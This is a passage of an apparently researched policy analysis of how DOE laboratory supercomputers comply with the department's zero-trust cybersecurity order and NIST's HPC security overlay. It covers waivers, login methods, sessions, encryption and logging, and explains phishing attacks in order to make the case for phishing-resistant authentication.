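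The Office of Science already had a similar process for logins. Its 2020 plan allows exceptions to the strongest form of multi-factor authentication if it would interfere with the mission, be technically incompatible with a system, or increase risk, or if the system belongs to certain categories. The authorizing official must approve each exception in writing, and the system should generally use another strong form instead. The plan moved these decisions from a departmental process to the sites. Office of Science staff check them during cybersecurity surveys, which they aim to hold at each laboratory every three years.

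No waiver for a named laboratory supercomputer is public. Under the order, waivers are kept in internal repositories, so the lack of a public one does not show whether Frontier or Perlmutter has a waiver or meets every requirement.

### Escapes that need no waiver

Some of the order's requirements contain their own limits. The clearest example is the encryption clause, which applies "if technically feasible" and then only "to the maximum extent possible". A laboratory that judged it infeasible to encrypt traffic between compute nodes would arguably be complying with the order without a waiver. The order does not define feasibility, so it is unclear whether encryption that works but slows a calculation by a fifth would count as infeasible. The clause also does not name anyone who must approve the judgement. This route is harder for outsiders to see than a waiver, because it need not leave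 an entry in the repository.

A low impact rating brings a shorter baseline of security controls and can also remove other duties. The Office of Science's 2020 plan excludes some accounts from its multi-factor authentication requirement if the system rates low for all three kinds of harm and has no special connection to more sensitive systems. It makes a similar allowance for low-rated systems that a laboratory designed for collaboration with outside scientists and keeps separate from the rest of its network.

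This exclusion is narrower than it looks. Under the plan, any system that holds controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled data, must be rated at least moderate, and even a machine that holds only publishable data may be rated that high. The newer Order 205.1D calls for phishing-resistant login on all systems, with no exception for low-rated ones. If the Office of Science has kept the exclusion, it now seems to need waivers to support it. Oak Ridge and NERSC ask their users for a second factor anyway.

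Systems with national security status follow a different set of security rules. Attachment 3 of the order places the department's classified systems under the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets those rules. The attachment still directs programme offices to include zero trust in their plans, and it requires multi-factor authentication and encryption for data in storage and in transit. Under National Security Memorandum 8, the head of the agency must approve any exception to those two measures. On paper, this approval is much harder to get than a waiver from a site's authorizing official. The chief information officer must keep records of exceptions, but these are internal.

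Under the order, existing systems also keep their authorisation to operate until it expires or a significant security change forces a new decision. A supercomputer authorised shortly before April 2024 would not have needed a new authorisation just because the department replaced the previous order.

### The 2026 overhaul of laboratory directives

On 13 August 2026 the Department of Energy announced updated laboratory directives that should leave scientists more time for research, according to its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026). The effort, formerly known as Project Velocity, revised or cancelled about 58 directives in its first phase, including 34 in Berkeley Lab's contract, according to the lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026).

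Order 205.1D appears to have come through the first phase unchanged. The department's announcement names no individual directives, but the contract of Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, still lists 205.1D, as it has since the contract was awarded. Fermilab updated that list on 18 August, five days after the announcement, adding new versions of the orders on emergency management and continuity of operations. The Department of Energy's directives page showed no successor to 205.1D in November 2025, before the overhaul. A later phase could still change the order. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) describes the August directives as only the first set.

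Cancelling the order would not immediately free the department's laboratories from it. Under a standard provision in 205.1D, a contractor whose contract includes a cancelled directive must keep following it until the contract is modified. The same provision delays new duties, because a laboratory whose contract contains an older order may keep following that order after the department has replaced it.

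### Berkeley Lab

Berkeley Lab publishes unusually detailed tables, which it calls crosswalks, that match each clause of an order with what the laboratory does about it. They are the laboratory's own account of its compliance, and some are out of date. For example, its index of computing requirements still gives 205.1C as the cybersecurity order in the contract, although the link beside it is labelled 205.1D. The page carries a warning that it is not the official record. The University of California's contract list is better evidence, and it includes the whole of 205.1D from April 2025.

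The older crosswalk is still a useful guide to the laboratory's obligations before then. It covers twelve clauses of 205.1C, none of which concerns zero trust. One clause required the contractor to consider federal initiatives, such as login with federal smart cards, where they suited the mission or the programme office's plan required them. Berkeley Lab responded that it adopts such initiatives "as mission appropriate" or in line with a 2010 programme plan. So at the deadline for agencies to reach OMB's zero-trust goals, Berkeley Lab's contract apparently contained no specific duty to pursue them. The laboratory could therefore have complied fully with its contract while the department was behind on the mandate.

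#### "DOE information systems"

A separate order, 206.2, governs identity and access. Some of its requirements apply only to a contractor that operates a "DOE information system". These include accepting federal smart cards from users who have them and choosing logins that match each system's risk. Berkeley Lab describes such systems as "systems whose primary purpose is to accomplish a Federal function". It states in its crosswalk that it has none, and marks most of the related requirements as not applicable.

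The statement covers the whole laboratory, so it must include NERSC. There is a reasonable case for this, because Perlmutter's main purpose is scientific research by people who mostly work outside the government, and the laboratory does not use it to pay benefits or process tax returns. But the department funds NERSC to support its own research programmes, and that could reasonably count as a federal function. The laboratory's chief information officer, who works for the contractor, decides whether a system meets the definition, so the contractor has considerable influence over whether it has a duty to comply.

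Berkeley Lab's statement concerns the identity order and would not apply directly to the cybersecurity order, Order 205.1D. That order has its own definition of a "DOE Federal System", which depends on whether the system "is used to accomplish a Federal function" rather than on its primary purpose. The definition excludes systems run by management and operating contractors unless they meet that test. More importantly, the contractor requirements in Attachment 1 apply to all systems that the government owns and a contractor operates. If the government owns Perlmutter, as is usual for major laboratory equipment, the duty to keep a zero-trust plan applies to it whether or not it is used for a federal function.

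#### Federal smart cards

Fewer than 50 people at Berkeley Lab have needed a federal smart card, because they hold a security clearance or serve the department's headquarters. The laboratory plans to issue cards to all eligible staff by 2032. Its contract gives 30 September of that year as the date for full implementation of the identity order, eight years after OMB's zero-trust deadline.

Berkeley Lab does not intend to require the cards for logging in to its computers. This does not in itself conflict with the zero-trust mandate, because Order 205.1D, like M-22-09, also accepts security keys. Few of NERSC's outside users could get a federal card anyway. The smart-card programme will therefore not solve the problem of one-time codes at NERSC, even after 2032.

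#### Who authorises NERSC

Under Order 205.1D, all authorizing officials must be federal employees. The Office of Science's plan is stricter. An official may appoint a representative to handle much of the work, but cannot delegate the decision to authorise a system or accept its risk. Berkeley Lab, however, describes authorisation as "a Laboratory function" and has operated that way since 2011. Its chief information officer has granted authority to operate to five groups of systems, or enclaves, including NERSC.

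The laboratory considers this consistent with the Office of Science's approach under 205.1D. The reason seems to be a risk agreement between the laboratory and the department's local site office, which the site office updated in December 2025. Federal officials agree to a general level of risk, and the laboratory's chief information officer then authorises enclaves within it. The laboratory reassesses its risks every year, and the department grades the University of California annually on how well it manages cybersecurity. Attachment 1 is compatible with this arrangement because it requires an approved authorisation and a federally approved process but does not specify who signs the letter for each system. The clause about federal employees is harder to reconcile with the arrangement, unless the site office's agreement counts as the real authorisation.

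A federal official at Berkeley Lab approves a level of risk for the laboratory, and the contractor makes many of the decisions about particular systems within that limit. Anyone looking for waivers could therefore miss a decision to leave part of NERSC's interior open, because it could appear as an accepted risk in an enclave's security plan without a separate request for a federal official to grant or refuse.

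## Logging in with phishing-resistant authentication

Outsiders can check compliance with the mandate's login rules more easily than with its other parts, because computing centres publish their login instructions. In 2026, users still usually logged in to the supercomputers at NERSC, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore by typing a one-time code. Order 205.1D bans such codes for staff, contractors and partners, because attackers can trick people into revealing them.

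### One attempted theft

Suppose a physicist with a NERSC account gets an email about an expiring allocation. The link leads to a copy of NERSC's login page at a slightly misspelt address. The physicist has an authenticator app on a phone. The app and NERSC's server share a secret, and each combines it with the time to compute the same six-digit code. As at Oak Ridge, the code soon changes and works only once, according to NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*. The theft goes like this:

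1. The physicist types a username, password and code into the fake page.
2. The thief's software passes all three to the real site within seconds.
3. The real server receives the right password and a current, unused code, and lets the thief in.
4. The fake page shows an error, and the physicist assumes a typing mistake.

The single-use rule doesn't help, because the thief is the first to use the code at the real site. The thief could instead use the password and code to get a 24-hour SSH key from NERSC's sshproxy service, and keep access long after the code had changed.

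Now suppose the physicist has a security key, a small device that plugs into the laptop. When the physicist registered it, the device created a pair of linked numbers, kept the private one and gave NERSC the public one. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the site it has actually reached, and the device signs both with the private number. On the fake page, the browser supplies the misspelt address. The device has no credential for that address, so it produces nothing the thief can use, and even if the page fools the physicist, there is no code to give away.

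A smart card stops the thief differently, by signing data from the particular encrypted connection between the user's computer and the server. The thief has one connection to the physicist and another to NERSC, so a signature made for one fails on the other. *Modern authentication for Federal Systems Integrators and Sub-contractors*, a brochure from the security-key maker Yubico, notes that NIST's guidelines recognise both methods as phishing-resistant. NIST calls matching the site's address "verifier name binding" and matching the connection "channel binding".

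Supercomputer users mostly log in through SSH rather than a web page, and security keys work there too. Nashed (2026), in *Modern SSH Authentication with FIDO2 Security Keys (ed25519-sk)*, explains that the private key stays inside the device, which signs when the SSH software requests a signature. The signature covers an identifier for that connection, so an attacker who intercepts it cannot use it for another.

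These methods protect only the login. Malicious software on the physicist's laptop could still act through an open session. A weaker fallback can also undo the protection. Berkeley Lab (2026) lets people who cannot use a passkey, a phishing-resistant credential stored on a phone or computer, choose "Sign in with an OTP" instead. It gives good practical reasons, such as new devices and remote desktops that don't support passkeys. But an attacker could use a fake page to tell people that passkeys are unavailable and collect the one-time code.

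### The order's login clauses

In Order 205.1D, the Department of Energy repeats M-22-09's ban on one-time codes and its requirement to offer the public a phishing-resistant option. The order also sets these conditions:

- All network users must log on with a federal smart card or another phishing-resistant credential that meets the highest of NIST's three levels, both for checking identity and for the login itself.
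- Remote users must have two factors, one of them on a device separate from the computer they are using.
- Remote connections must close automatically after 12 hours.
- People may reach the department's resources only from approved government-furnished equipment or through another approved solution, such as a virtual desktop.

A code-generating fob meets the condition of being separate from the laptop but not the condition of resisting phishing. The reverse is true of a passkey stored on the laptop. A centre whose practice differs from these clauses is not necessarily in breach, since the contractor's attachment omits them and any waivers are in internal files.

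### Tokens and identity checks at four laboratories

NERSC users type their password and code as a single string. They can have up to four tokens, and NERSC lists several desktop programs for people without a smartphone. One of these, Yubico Authenticator, needs a YubiKey, a brand of security key. Used this way, the YubiKey only supplies a code for the user to type, and a thief can relay that code like any other.

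At Oak Ridge, most outside users have the fob described earlier. Laboratory staff who use RSA's phone app type an eight-digit code without a PIN, according to OLCF. Ascent, a training machine, is the only system exempt from two-factor login. OLCF's *Authenticating* also describes "Open" accounts, whose holders log in with only a password.

Argonne requires every user to log in with a one-time code from a phone app or a physical token. ALCF's *User Authentication Policy* bases this requirement on Revision 3 of NIST's catalogue of security controls and aims for a moderate level of security. Revision 3 is much older than the zero-trust mandate, and NIST has published two full revisions of the catalogue since then.

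Livermore belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Livermore Computing divides its machines into an open collaboration zone, a restricted zone and a classified zone. Livermore's own users and many collaborators log in over SSH with a PIN and a code from an RSA token. The same token works in the open and classified zones, with a different PIN for each, but the restricted zone requires a separate token.

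Many users from Los Alamos and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories, instead log in at Livermore with a Kerberos ticket, a temporary digital credential, and type no password there. Whether this resists phishing depends on how they obtained the ticket. Livermore Computing goes further on its unclassified websites, where it now accepts federal smart cards and the YubiKeys that Sandia and Los Alamos issue. But those sites still accept RSA tokens, which the order requires systems to stop supporting.

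Identity checks vary more than tokens do. Argonne, like Oak Ridge, verifies the user's identity before activating a physical token, according to ALCF's *How To Obtain a Token*. A user who chooses the phone app enrols through an emailed link and picks a PIN, and the instructions include no further identity check. A NERSC user who has lost every token can enter a password and receive a one-time code by email, so in that case the second factor is only as secure as the user's email account.

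The centres may check identity earlier, when they approve an account. But enrolment by emailed link is still unlikely to meet NIST's highest assurance level, and a typed code cannot meet it.

| Requirement in the order | NERSC | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one-time codes | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch for users with RSA tokens |
| One factor on a separate device | Mismatch if the code program runs on the same computer | Met by the fob | Met by the token or phone | Met by the RSA token |
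| Log-off after 12 hours | Unclear; a key can open new connections for 24 hours | No limit stated | No limit stated | No limit stated |
| Approved equipment only | Apparent mismatch; no restriction stated | Apparent mismatch; no restriction stated | Mismatch; users secure their own computers | Apparent mismatch in the open zone |

No public waiver or contract term explains any of these mismatches. Livermore's are the hardest to interpret, because the order preserves the NNSA administrator's power to set separate policies and the lab's classified machines follow other rules.

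#### The 12-hour limit

NERSC's 24-hour key does not directly contradict the 12-hour rule. The rule limits how long each connection stays open, but a user can keep opening new ones until the key expires. NERSC could cut every connection at 12 hours and still let the user reconnect without a code. That would satisfy the order's wording but defeat its apparent purpose of making people prove their identity again.

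Livermore advises users from the other weapons laboratories on SSH settings that stop idle connections from timing out. Those settings would not override a fixed 12-hour limit. At Oak Ridge, users can run tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session running after they disconnect, so a forced log-off there would require a new login but would not necessarily stop their work.

#### The equipment clause

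Argonne's user terms depart furthest from the equipment clause. ALCF's *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory’s Information Technology Access Agreement* (May 2026), which came two years after the order, makes users responsible for keeping their own "remote system" secure and free of malware, and for reporting breaches of it. This clearly implies that the laboratory does not control the computer.

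A laboratory could argue that a login node is itself an "approved solution" because it resembles a virtual desktop, which lets someone on a private laptop work on a government computer without copying the work to the laptop. The argument is plausible for typing commands but weaker for file transfers, which put the data on the user's machine. The arrangement would also need approval, which none of the four centres' login instructions mentions.

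### Automated workflows and data transfers

Research software often has to log in when nobody is present. For example, a telescope might send images to a supercomputer every night for a program there to analyze. If logging in required a person to touch a security key, the transfer could not begin.

NERSC built sshproxy partly for such cases. According to NERSC training slides (2019), the service signs a user's SSH key and attaches an expiry date and other restrictions. NERSC's machines then accept the key until it expires. A project that needs a longer-lived key must describe its workflow, and staff review the request. In *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, NERSC staff recall that the harder problems in introducing multi-factor login were social rather than technical, and say that sshproxy reduced the burden on users and staff.

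Projects at NERSC can also have a shared account. NERSC's *Collaboration Accounts* explains that a member can get a key for it with a personal password and code, so the login still begins with an identifiable person. Argonne bans group accounts.

The other centres' general login instructions make less allowance for automation. Oak Ridge requires SSH software that can prompt the user to type a code. Livermore permits passwordless SSH keys only between its own machines, according to Livermore Computing's *Access Prerequisites*. The order has no separate login rule for automated accounts, so it is unclear whether a long-lived key used by a program needs a waiver.

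NERSC accepts the same 24-hour key for data transfers as for ordinary logins. A user who has logged in to one NERSC machine can move to another, including a data transfer node, without a further check. This is convenient for researchers but conflicts with the zero-trust principle that permission for one resource should not carry over to another.

Argonne uses Globus, a service that moves large files between institutions. ALCF's *Using Globus* tells users to activate the connection with a one-time code. Project leaders can also share data with outside collaborators through "guest collections". ALCF's *Sharing Data on Eagle Using Globus Guest Collections* explains that the leader sets the permissions and needs an active Argonne account. If that account lapses, the collection becomes inaccessible.

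### Partner or member of the public

The order keeps M-22-09's distinction between partners and the public, so it is still unclear which group outside scientists belong to. The better reading is that they are partners, in which case the centres would have to stop accepting one-time codes from them.

The mismatch would remain even if the scientists were treated as members of the public. A public-facing system must still offer a phishing-resistant option, and the SSH instructions at NERSC, Oak Ridge and Argonne list none for outside university users. A centre could reply that a login node is not "public-facing", because only approved users have accounts, but that would make the users look more like partners. The separate clause about "all network users" does not distinguish between partners and the public.

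Oak Ridge and Argonne already post physical tokens to users, so they could post security keys instead. The software may be a bigger obstacle. According to the instructions for Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputer that accepts security keys over SSH, older versions of Linux come with incompatible software. Using a phone as the key requires a Bluetooth feature that many SSH versions lack. If a user is too slow to touch the key, the server counts a failed login, and it may restrict further attempts after repeated failures. RSA, which supplies the tokens at Oak Ridge and Livermore, may make some of this easier. It has extended its phishing-resistant login to Linux, according to the FIDO Alliance's *RSA Extends Passwordless Authentication to Linux Environments*.

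#### Logging in through a home institution

Federated identity would spare the centres from issuing security keys to every user. A scientist logs in through their home university or laboratory, which then vouches for them to the computing centre. If the home institution uses security keys, the whole login can resist phishing.

NERSC began offering this to Berkeley Lab staff on 29 November 2021 and expected that more than two-thirds of its users would soon be able to use it. It later told users that it had added most Energy Department laboratories and planned to admit other American institutions in the second half of that year. NERSC's *Federated Identity* shows that the service was still limited to Energy Department institutions in mid-2026, so the university researchers who most need an alternative still could not use it.

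Universities will have to belong to InCommon, the American federation for academic logins, send NERSC basic details such as the user's name and email address, and take part in a joint scheme for handling security incidents. None of these conditions requires phishing-resistant login. NERSC does not require its own code if the home institution signals that the user logged in with multiple factors, but its instructions do not specify which kind. Users also have to keep their NERSC password and token, so they can still log in by that weaker method.

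Researchers can log in to eRA Commons, the National Institutes of Health's system for managing research grants, through their university if it meets the agency's two-factor standard. Otherwise, NIH sends them to Login.gov, the government's shared login service. The Energy Department could use a similar fallback for scientists whose universities do not qualify, provided the fallback required a phishing-resistant method.

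### A job that outlasts its login

Suppose a researcher obtains a 24-hour key from NERSC at 9 a.m. on Monday, logs in at once and submits a 48-hour job. The job waits in the queue until 2 a.m. on Tuesday.

| Time | Event | What happens to the job |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The researcher enters a password and code, then submits the job | It joins the queue |
| Monday, 9 p.m. | The connection closes, if NERSC applies the order's 12-hour limit | It keeps its place |
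| Tuesday, 2 a.m. | The scheduler starts the job | It runs under the researcher's account |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The key expires | It continues |
| Thursday, 2 a.m. | The job finishes | It has run for 41 hours since the key expired |

During those 41 hours, the operating system still checks the account's permissions whenever the job opens a file, and the scheduler enforces the time limit. Before starting the job, the scheduler normally also checks that the project has computing time left.

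The system does not require another code, check the laptop or verify that the researcher still works at the same university. When the researcher returns on Thursday to collect the results, the key has expired, and NERSC's server prompts for a password and code without displaying a message about the expired key.

This does not breach the 12-hour clause, which covers remote connections, not programs left running. But it limits the protection a short-lived key provides. A thief who had the key for ten minutes could submit a job that ran for two days, and a job can often submit another before it ends. Staff would have to cancel the jobs as well as block the login. A centre could reduce the risk without needing staff overnight, for example by having software check hourly that each running job's account is still in good standing.

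### The European thefts of 2020

Attackers used stolen login credentials to break into European supercomputing centres in May 2020. Incident responders at EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, reported that the attackers used compromised SSH credentials to move between sites and mined cryptocurrency on some machines. The operators of ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, replaced all users' passwords and SSH keys. Public accounts do not establish how the attackers got their first credentials, so the intrusions may not have begun with phishing.

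An ordinary SSH key is a file on the user's computer. It resists a fake login page fairly well because the user has nothing to type, but an intruder who copies the file can use it from anywhere until someone revokes it. A passphrase on the file helps, but the server cannot check whether the file has one. Many researchers have accounts at several centres and keep keys for one centre on another's machines, so a break-in at one centre can lead to a break-in at another.

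Requiring a typed code as well as a key would have stopped a thief who had only the copied key file. If the keys had expired as NERSC's do, a stolen one would in most cases have worked for no more than a day, and a security key would have prevented the copying. The typed codes that the order bans are therefore much better than the unprotected keys that many research centres once accepted. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Two-Factor Authentication* cites a departmental requirement for two factors at its gateways and says that the gateways support SSH keys. If an ordinary key file were accepted there without a second check, some of the 2020 risk would remain.

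None of these methods would have fully contained an intruder who gained administrator rights on a login node. At NERSC, free movement between machines would help such an intruder, and agent forwarding might too. NERSC's recommended SSH settings turn on agent forwarding, which lets someone working on a NERSC machine log in elsewhere with a key that stays on their laptop. An intruder in control of the NERSC machine could request signatures from that key while the user was connected. A security key that required a touch for each signature would make this harder.

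### Isambard

Alam and colleagues built federated login into Isambard-AI from the start. Its first phase arrived in Bristol at the end of March 2024, and they completed the login and security work in less than six months. They started with a small team and few older systems to accommodate, which they see as a considerable advantage.

Researchers cannot complete registration without an invitation, even if they have a valid university login. The centre creates a project and appoints a leader, who invites the other members. Most users identify themselves through MyAccessID, a European service that connects university login systems. People from companies and government bodies, including what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, use a separate "identity provider of last resort".

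To connect over SSH, a researcher runs a small program on a laptop:

1. The program sends the researcher's public key to Isambard's login service and opens a web page.
2. The researcher logs in through a home institution.
3. Isambard's project database confirms which projects the researcher may use.
4. The service signs the key and returns a certificate that works for a short time.
5. The researcher connects through a jump host, a locked-down computer that only passes SSH connections to the login nodes.

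Each researcher has a different username for every project, so access to one project does not automatically give access to another. If a researcher leaves the university, their university login stops working and Isambard issues them no new certificates. Staff outside the Isambard team can use a "kill switch" to disconnect one user or shut off the jump hosts entirely. Alam and colleagues do not explain whether the switch also cancels jobs that are already running.

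NERSC's sshproxy also issues short-lived certificates, and departmental staff can obtain them through their home laboratories. Isambard's main advance is that it ties the certificate to current project membership and has opened federated login to universities from the beginning. The University of Cambridge hosts Dawn, the other machine in Britain's national AI research resource, but its *MultiFactor Authentication (MFA)* describes a different login method, six-digit codes, for the university's own supercomputing service.

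Isambard would not clearly satisfy the American order either. Its administrators, about 20 people, must use hardware security keys, but ordinary researchers use whatever login method their home institution provides, which may be a typed code. The described login steps also include no check that a researcher's laptop has its security updates.

Alam and colleagues did not cover encryption of the high-speed network and parallel file systems in their paper, citing performance and functional concerns. Work on encryption and on separating users inside the machine was still under way. They had not yet received an independent assessment against Britain's government cybersecurity framework, and they expected the zones to become harder to manage as they added users and services.

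## The NIST security overlay for supercomputers

The order's login rules make no special provision for supercomputers, but NIST has adapted the underlying security controls for these machines. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue behind the federal baselines, describes its controls as "flexible and customizable". An agency can tailor a baseline itself or start from an overlay, a published set of changes for one kind of system. NIST released an overlay for supercomputers, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), as Special Publication (SP) 800-234 on 4 May 2026.

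The overlay came from NIST's High-Performance Computing Security Working Group, which anyone can join by subscribing to its mailing list. The group's tasks included recommending best practices and laying a foundation for an overlay, according to *NIST HPC Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024). That foundation is SP 800-223, a guide that Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues published in February 2024.

### The four zones

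Supercomputers differ so much that sites have trouble sharing security solutions. The 2024 guide therefore gives operators a common reference architecture, which divides any supercomputer into four zones by function.

| Zone | What it contains | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes and web portals | Password guessing, hijacked sessions, floods of traffic, and malicious files that users download by mistake |
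| Management | The scheduler and the servers for configuration, accounts and logs | Intruders who take over a privileged program or try to log in as an administrator |
| Computing | Compute nodes and the fast network between them | Data leaks between users, faulty user programs, and jobs unrelated to the machine's mission |
| Data storage | Parallel file systems and archives | Deleted, corrupted or falsified data, failed disks, and file names that reveal sensitive information |

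Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. Its nodes work much like office servers, so ordinary security tools can protect them. The management zone has stricter rules because ordinary users don't need to log in there. An administrator typically logs in to the access zone first and then passes a further check, for example at a bastion host, a locked-down computer that controls entry to the management zone.

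Guo and colleagues strongly recommend separate physical networks for administrators' commands and for job and storage traffic, and a site may add a third for users. The administrators' network reaches small controllers built into the nodes, which can switch a node off or replace its operating system even if the node has stopped responding. With separate networks, an intruder with only a stolen user account has no direct route to those controllers.

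The four zones are not independent barriers, however. The guide acknowledges that administrator privileges on the storage systems cannot be effectively separated from those on the machine they serve. It similarly warns that root access on one compute node may amount to root access everywhere. The zone map is most useful against an intruder who has not yet gained administrator privileges.

### Why office security tools fit badly

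Forensic software can preserve the contents of a single server's memory and hard drive after a break-in, but installing it on every compute and storage node of a supercomputer would be unreasonable, according to the guide. Some security tools don't work on nodes that keep their files on remote storage. Scanning for malware is also a problem because a supercomputer can easily hold a petabyte of data, and scanning it can slow running jobs.

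Security teams at computing centres sometimes write their own tools instead, but the organisation may refuse to accept these tools, which may also introduce new vulnerabilities. Standard configuration checklists also tend to be written for servers or desktops. Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos worked with the Defense Information Systems Agency to produce a checklist for TOSS 4, an operating system for supercomputers, but the guide calls for a more general set of checklists.

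Guo and colleagues recommend that sites measure how much each tool slows the machine, plan security when they design a system, and apply different rules to different kinds of node. They also recommend cleaning compute nodes between jobs, for instance by resetting graphics processors, checking firmware or rebooting. Each step delays the next job, so a site has to balance cleaning against keeping the machine busy.

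SP 800-223 is "a conceptual guide, not a checklist of requirements", but it has influenced real systems. NIST reports that Amazon's cloud business advises customers on building systems in line with it and that Isambard-AI followed its recommendations.

### From guide to overlay

Seventeen people wrote the overlay, two from NIST and the others from Argonne, Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, NASA, the Defense Department's supercomputing programme, the Ohio Supercomputer Center and two universities. They include Prout and Reuther, whose account of separating users at MIT Lincoln Laboratory was discussed earlier. Argonne is the only Office of Science laboratory represented.

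Supercomputer operators largely wrote the exceptions to the security rules that apply to them. They know which safeguards would break a supercomputer, but they also have an interest in less demanding requirements.

The overlay starts from NIST's moderate baseline of 287 controls, tailors 60 of them, and leaves the other 227 unchanged. It also adds one control from outside the baseline, AC-10, which limits how many sessions a user can have open at once.

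Tailoring takes two forms: supplemental guidance on how to apply a control, and discussion of why a supercomputer might need different treatment. In the draft by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), 37 of the 60 controls have discussion only. Some of the largest concessions are in the discussions, so the form of tailoring is a poor guide to its importance.

NIST published the draft on 1 May 2025 and asked for comments by 3 July, a deadline it later extended to 4 August, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page. The final version appeared nine months after comments closed. It has the same authors, baseline and number of tailored controls as the draft.

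The final abstract differs slightly from the draft. It lists simulations first among the uses of supercomputers, where the draft listed AI training first. It also describes high performance as "a fundamental requirement" and names the intended readers, including compliance officers and system administrators.

NIST's release notice (2026) lists no changes to individual controls. NIST warned commenters that their submissions were subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, but it has not posted them on its pages for the draft or the working group, so it is unclear whether anyone objected to the concessions. The draft treats the main controls as follows, but a site that applies them should check the final wording.

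### Sessions and privileges

Control AC-2(5) in NIST's catalogue ordinarily requires users to log out after a set period of inactivity, which might be 15 minutes in an office. The organisation also defines when the system must end a session (AC-12) and when users must prove their identity again (IA-11).

Guo and colleagues relax all three controls for supercomputer users in their draft. On login nodes, sites can still log out inactive users if their programs keep running, and Guo and colleagues suggest teaching users to work in tmux or a similar program to make that possible. On compute nodes, sites should not log out users with running jobs, because a process that looks idle may be waiting for another node to finish. They also note that sites often set the interval for proving identity again "to infinity". The normal rules still apply to administrators in the management and storage zones.

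The draft suggests a screen lock on the user's own computer to compensate for longer sessions, but notes that this reduces the risk only if the site can control that computer. Open-science centres, which have the most outside users, generally can't control their users' computers.

None of this cancels the Energy Department's 12-hour limit on remote connections, which does not cover running jobs anyway.

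The overlay is stricter on least privilege. It leaves the basic control, AC-6, unchanged, and related controls apply it through specific rules for each zone. Users can reach a compute node only while the scheduler has assigned it to them, and only administrators can log in to the management and storage servers. An administrator who wants to run a calculation should use a separate ordinary account, since a mistake made with root access could damage the whole machine.

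Under another control, AC-3, privileges in one zone "may not be automatically cascaded to another zone". This comes close to the zero-trust tenet that permission to use one resource should not carry over to the next. But under the draft's discussion of IA-11, users should need no "additional authorization" to reach stored data once they have entered the system. The two passages are hard to reconcile unless file permissions, which the operating system still enforces, count as the separate check on storage.

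### Boundaries and encryption

Control SC-7, on boundary protection, requires an organisation to monitor and control traffic at the system's outer edge and at key points inside it. One of its enhancements requires blocking all traffic that the organisation has not specifically allowed. The overlay does not change SC-7 or its five enhancements in the moderate baseline, so they apply to supercomputers as written.

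Control AC-4 governs the flow of information, and under the overlay, users' connections from outside should go through the access zone. If inspecting a large transfer would slow it down, the site can inspect a copy instead. This relaxes the control, because a firewall in the path can stop a malicious file, while software that inspects a copy may only detect the file after it has arrived.

The other control, CA-9, ordinarily requires an organisation to authorise and document connections between the parts of a system. Guo and colleagues treat all four zones as "one unified system component" and classify the connections that jobs make between compute nodes as authorised. This passage is only a discussion. The approach is sensible for record-keeping, because a large job may open thousands of connections, too many to approve one by one. It also supports treating the whole machine as a single resource,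 which would leave most of its interior inside one zone of implicit trust.

#### Data in transit

Controls SC-8 and SC-8(1) normally require an organisation to protect data as it travels, mainly by encrypting it. The draft keeps this requirement in full for connections from outside the supercomputer. For traffic inside it, such as MPI traffic, the draft says that encryption "may not be practical at this time" and suggests private networks that outside computers cannot reach.

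The overlay departs most clearly from zero trust by relying on a private network to protect MPI messages. Zero trust was meant to replace this kind of protection, which depends on where messages travel and does nothing against an intruder who already controls a compute node.

The draft offers little evidence for the concession. NIST expects an overlay to contain enough detail to justify its changes, but the draft includes no measurements of how encryption would affect performance, even though the 2024 guide recommends making them. Specialists' views also differed. NIST's *5th High Performance Computing Security Workshop Final Agenda* (2025) lists a talk by Eric Eilertson of Microsoft on encrypting supercomputer networks without affecting performance, at a workshop held a week after the draft appeared. The draft says that internal encryption may become feasible as hardware and software improve.

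#### Data at rest

SC-28 requires protection for stored data, and its enhancement SC-28(1) requires encryption. The overlay explains SC-28(1) but does not change it. A site may use different methods for different storage systems, based on speed and risk. The overlay therefore gives less support to a laboratory that leaves its parallel file system unencrypted than to one that leaves MPI traffic unencrypted.

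According to the 2024 guide, encrypting a whole file system doesn't separate one user's data from another's. Giving each user or group a separate key would do that, and could also keep administrators from reading the files.

### Scanning, logging and patching

Under control SI-3, organisations ordinarily install malware protection where data enters and leaves a system, scan the system periodically, and check files from outside as they arrive. The overlay lets a site adjust this by zone if scanning slows the machine or endangers its mission. Guo and colleagues consider real-time scanning of running processes the most effective method, and they consider periodic scans of large file systems often infeasible. As a compromise, the 2024 guide suggests scanning files as users write them and running further scans in batches later.

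The draft also assumes that the computers users connect from have malware protection because the users' organisations require it. An open-science centre such as Argonne's, which leaves that protection to its users, mostly has to trust that they have it.

Control AU-2 ordinarily requires an organisation to decide which events to record and to explain why those events are enough to investigate an incident. On a supercomputer, thousands of nodes may record the same event at once, and the volume can slow the machine. The overlay therefore allows sites to remove duplicates and, where the risk is tolerable, record fewer kinds of event. The management zone should have the most detailed logs, followed by the access, storage and computing zones in that order.

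That order makes sense if the main concern is a stolen administrator account, but it relaxes logging most in the computing zone, where direct transfers between nodes already make an intruder hard to spot. Another discussion warns sites to be especially careful about reducing logging of privileged users' actions. Letting the central log server fail would also be risky, because nodes without disks have nowhere else to keep their records. For detailed advice, the draft refers sites to M-21-31, the OMB logging memorandum that M-26-14 has since replaced.

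Control SI-2 requires organisations to install security updates within a period they choose. The overlay only explains why this can be difficult. A site may have to wait for its vendor, and a job may run past the patching deadline. The draft says such cases need "special handling" but doesn't define it. A site could stop the job, wait for it to finish or update idle nodes first, and the overlay sets no maximum delay for any of these.

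Several other controls show how uneven the tailoring is.

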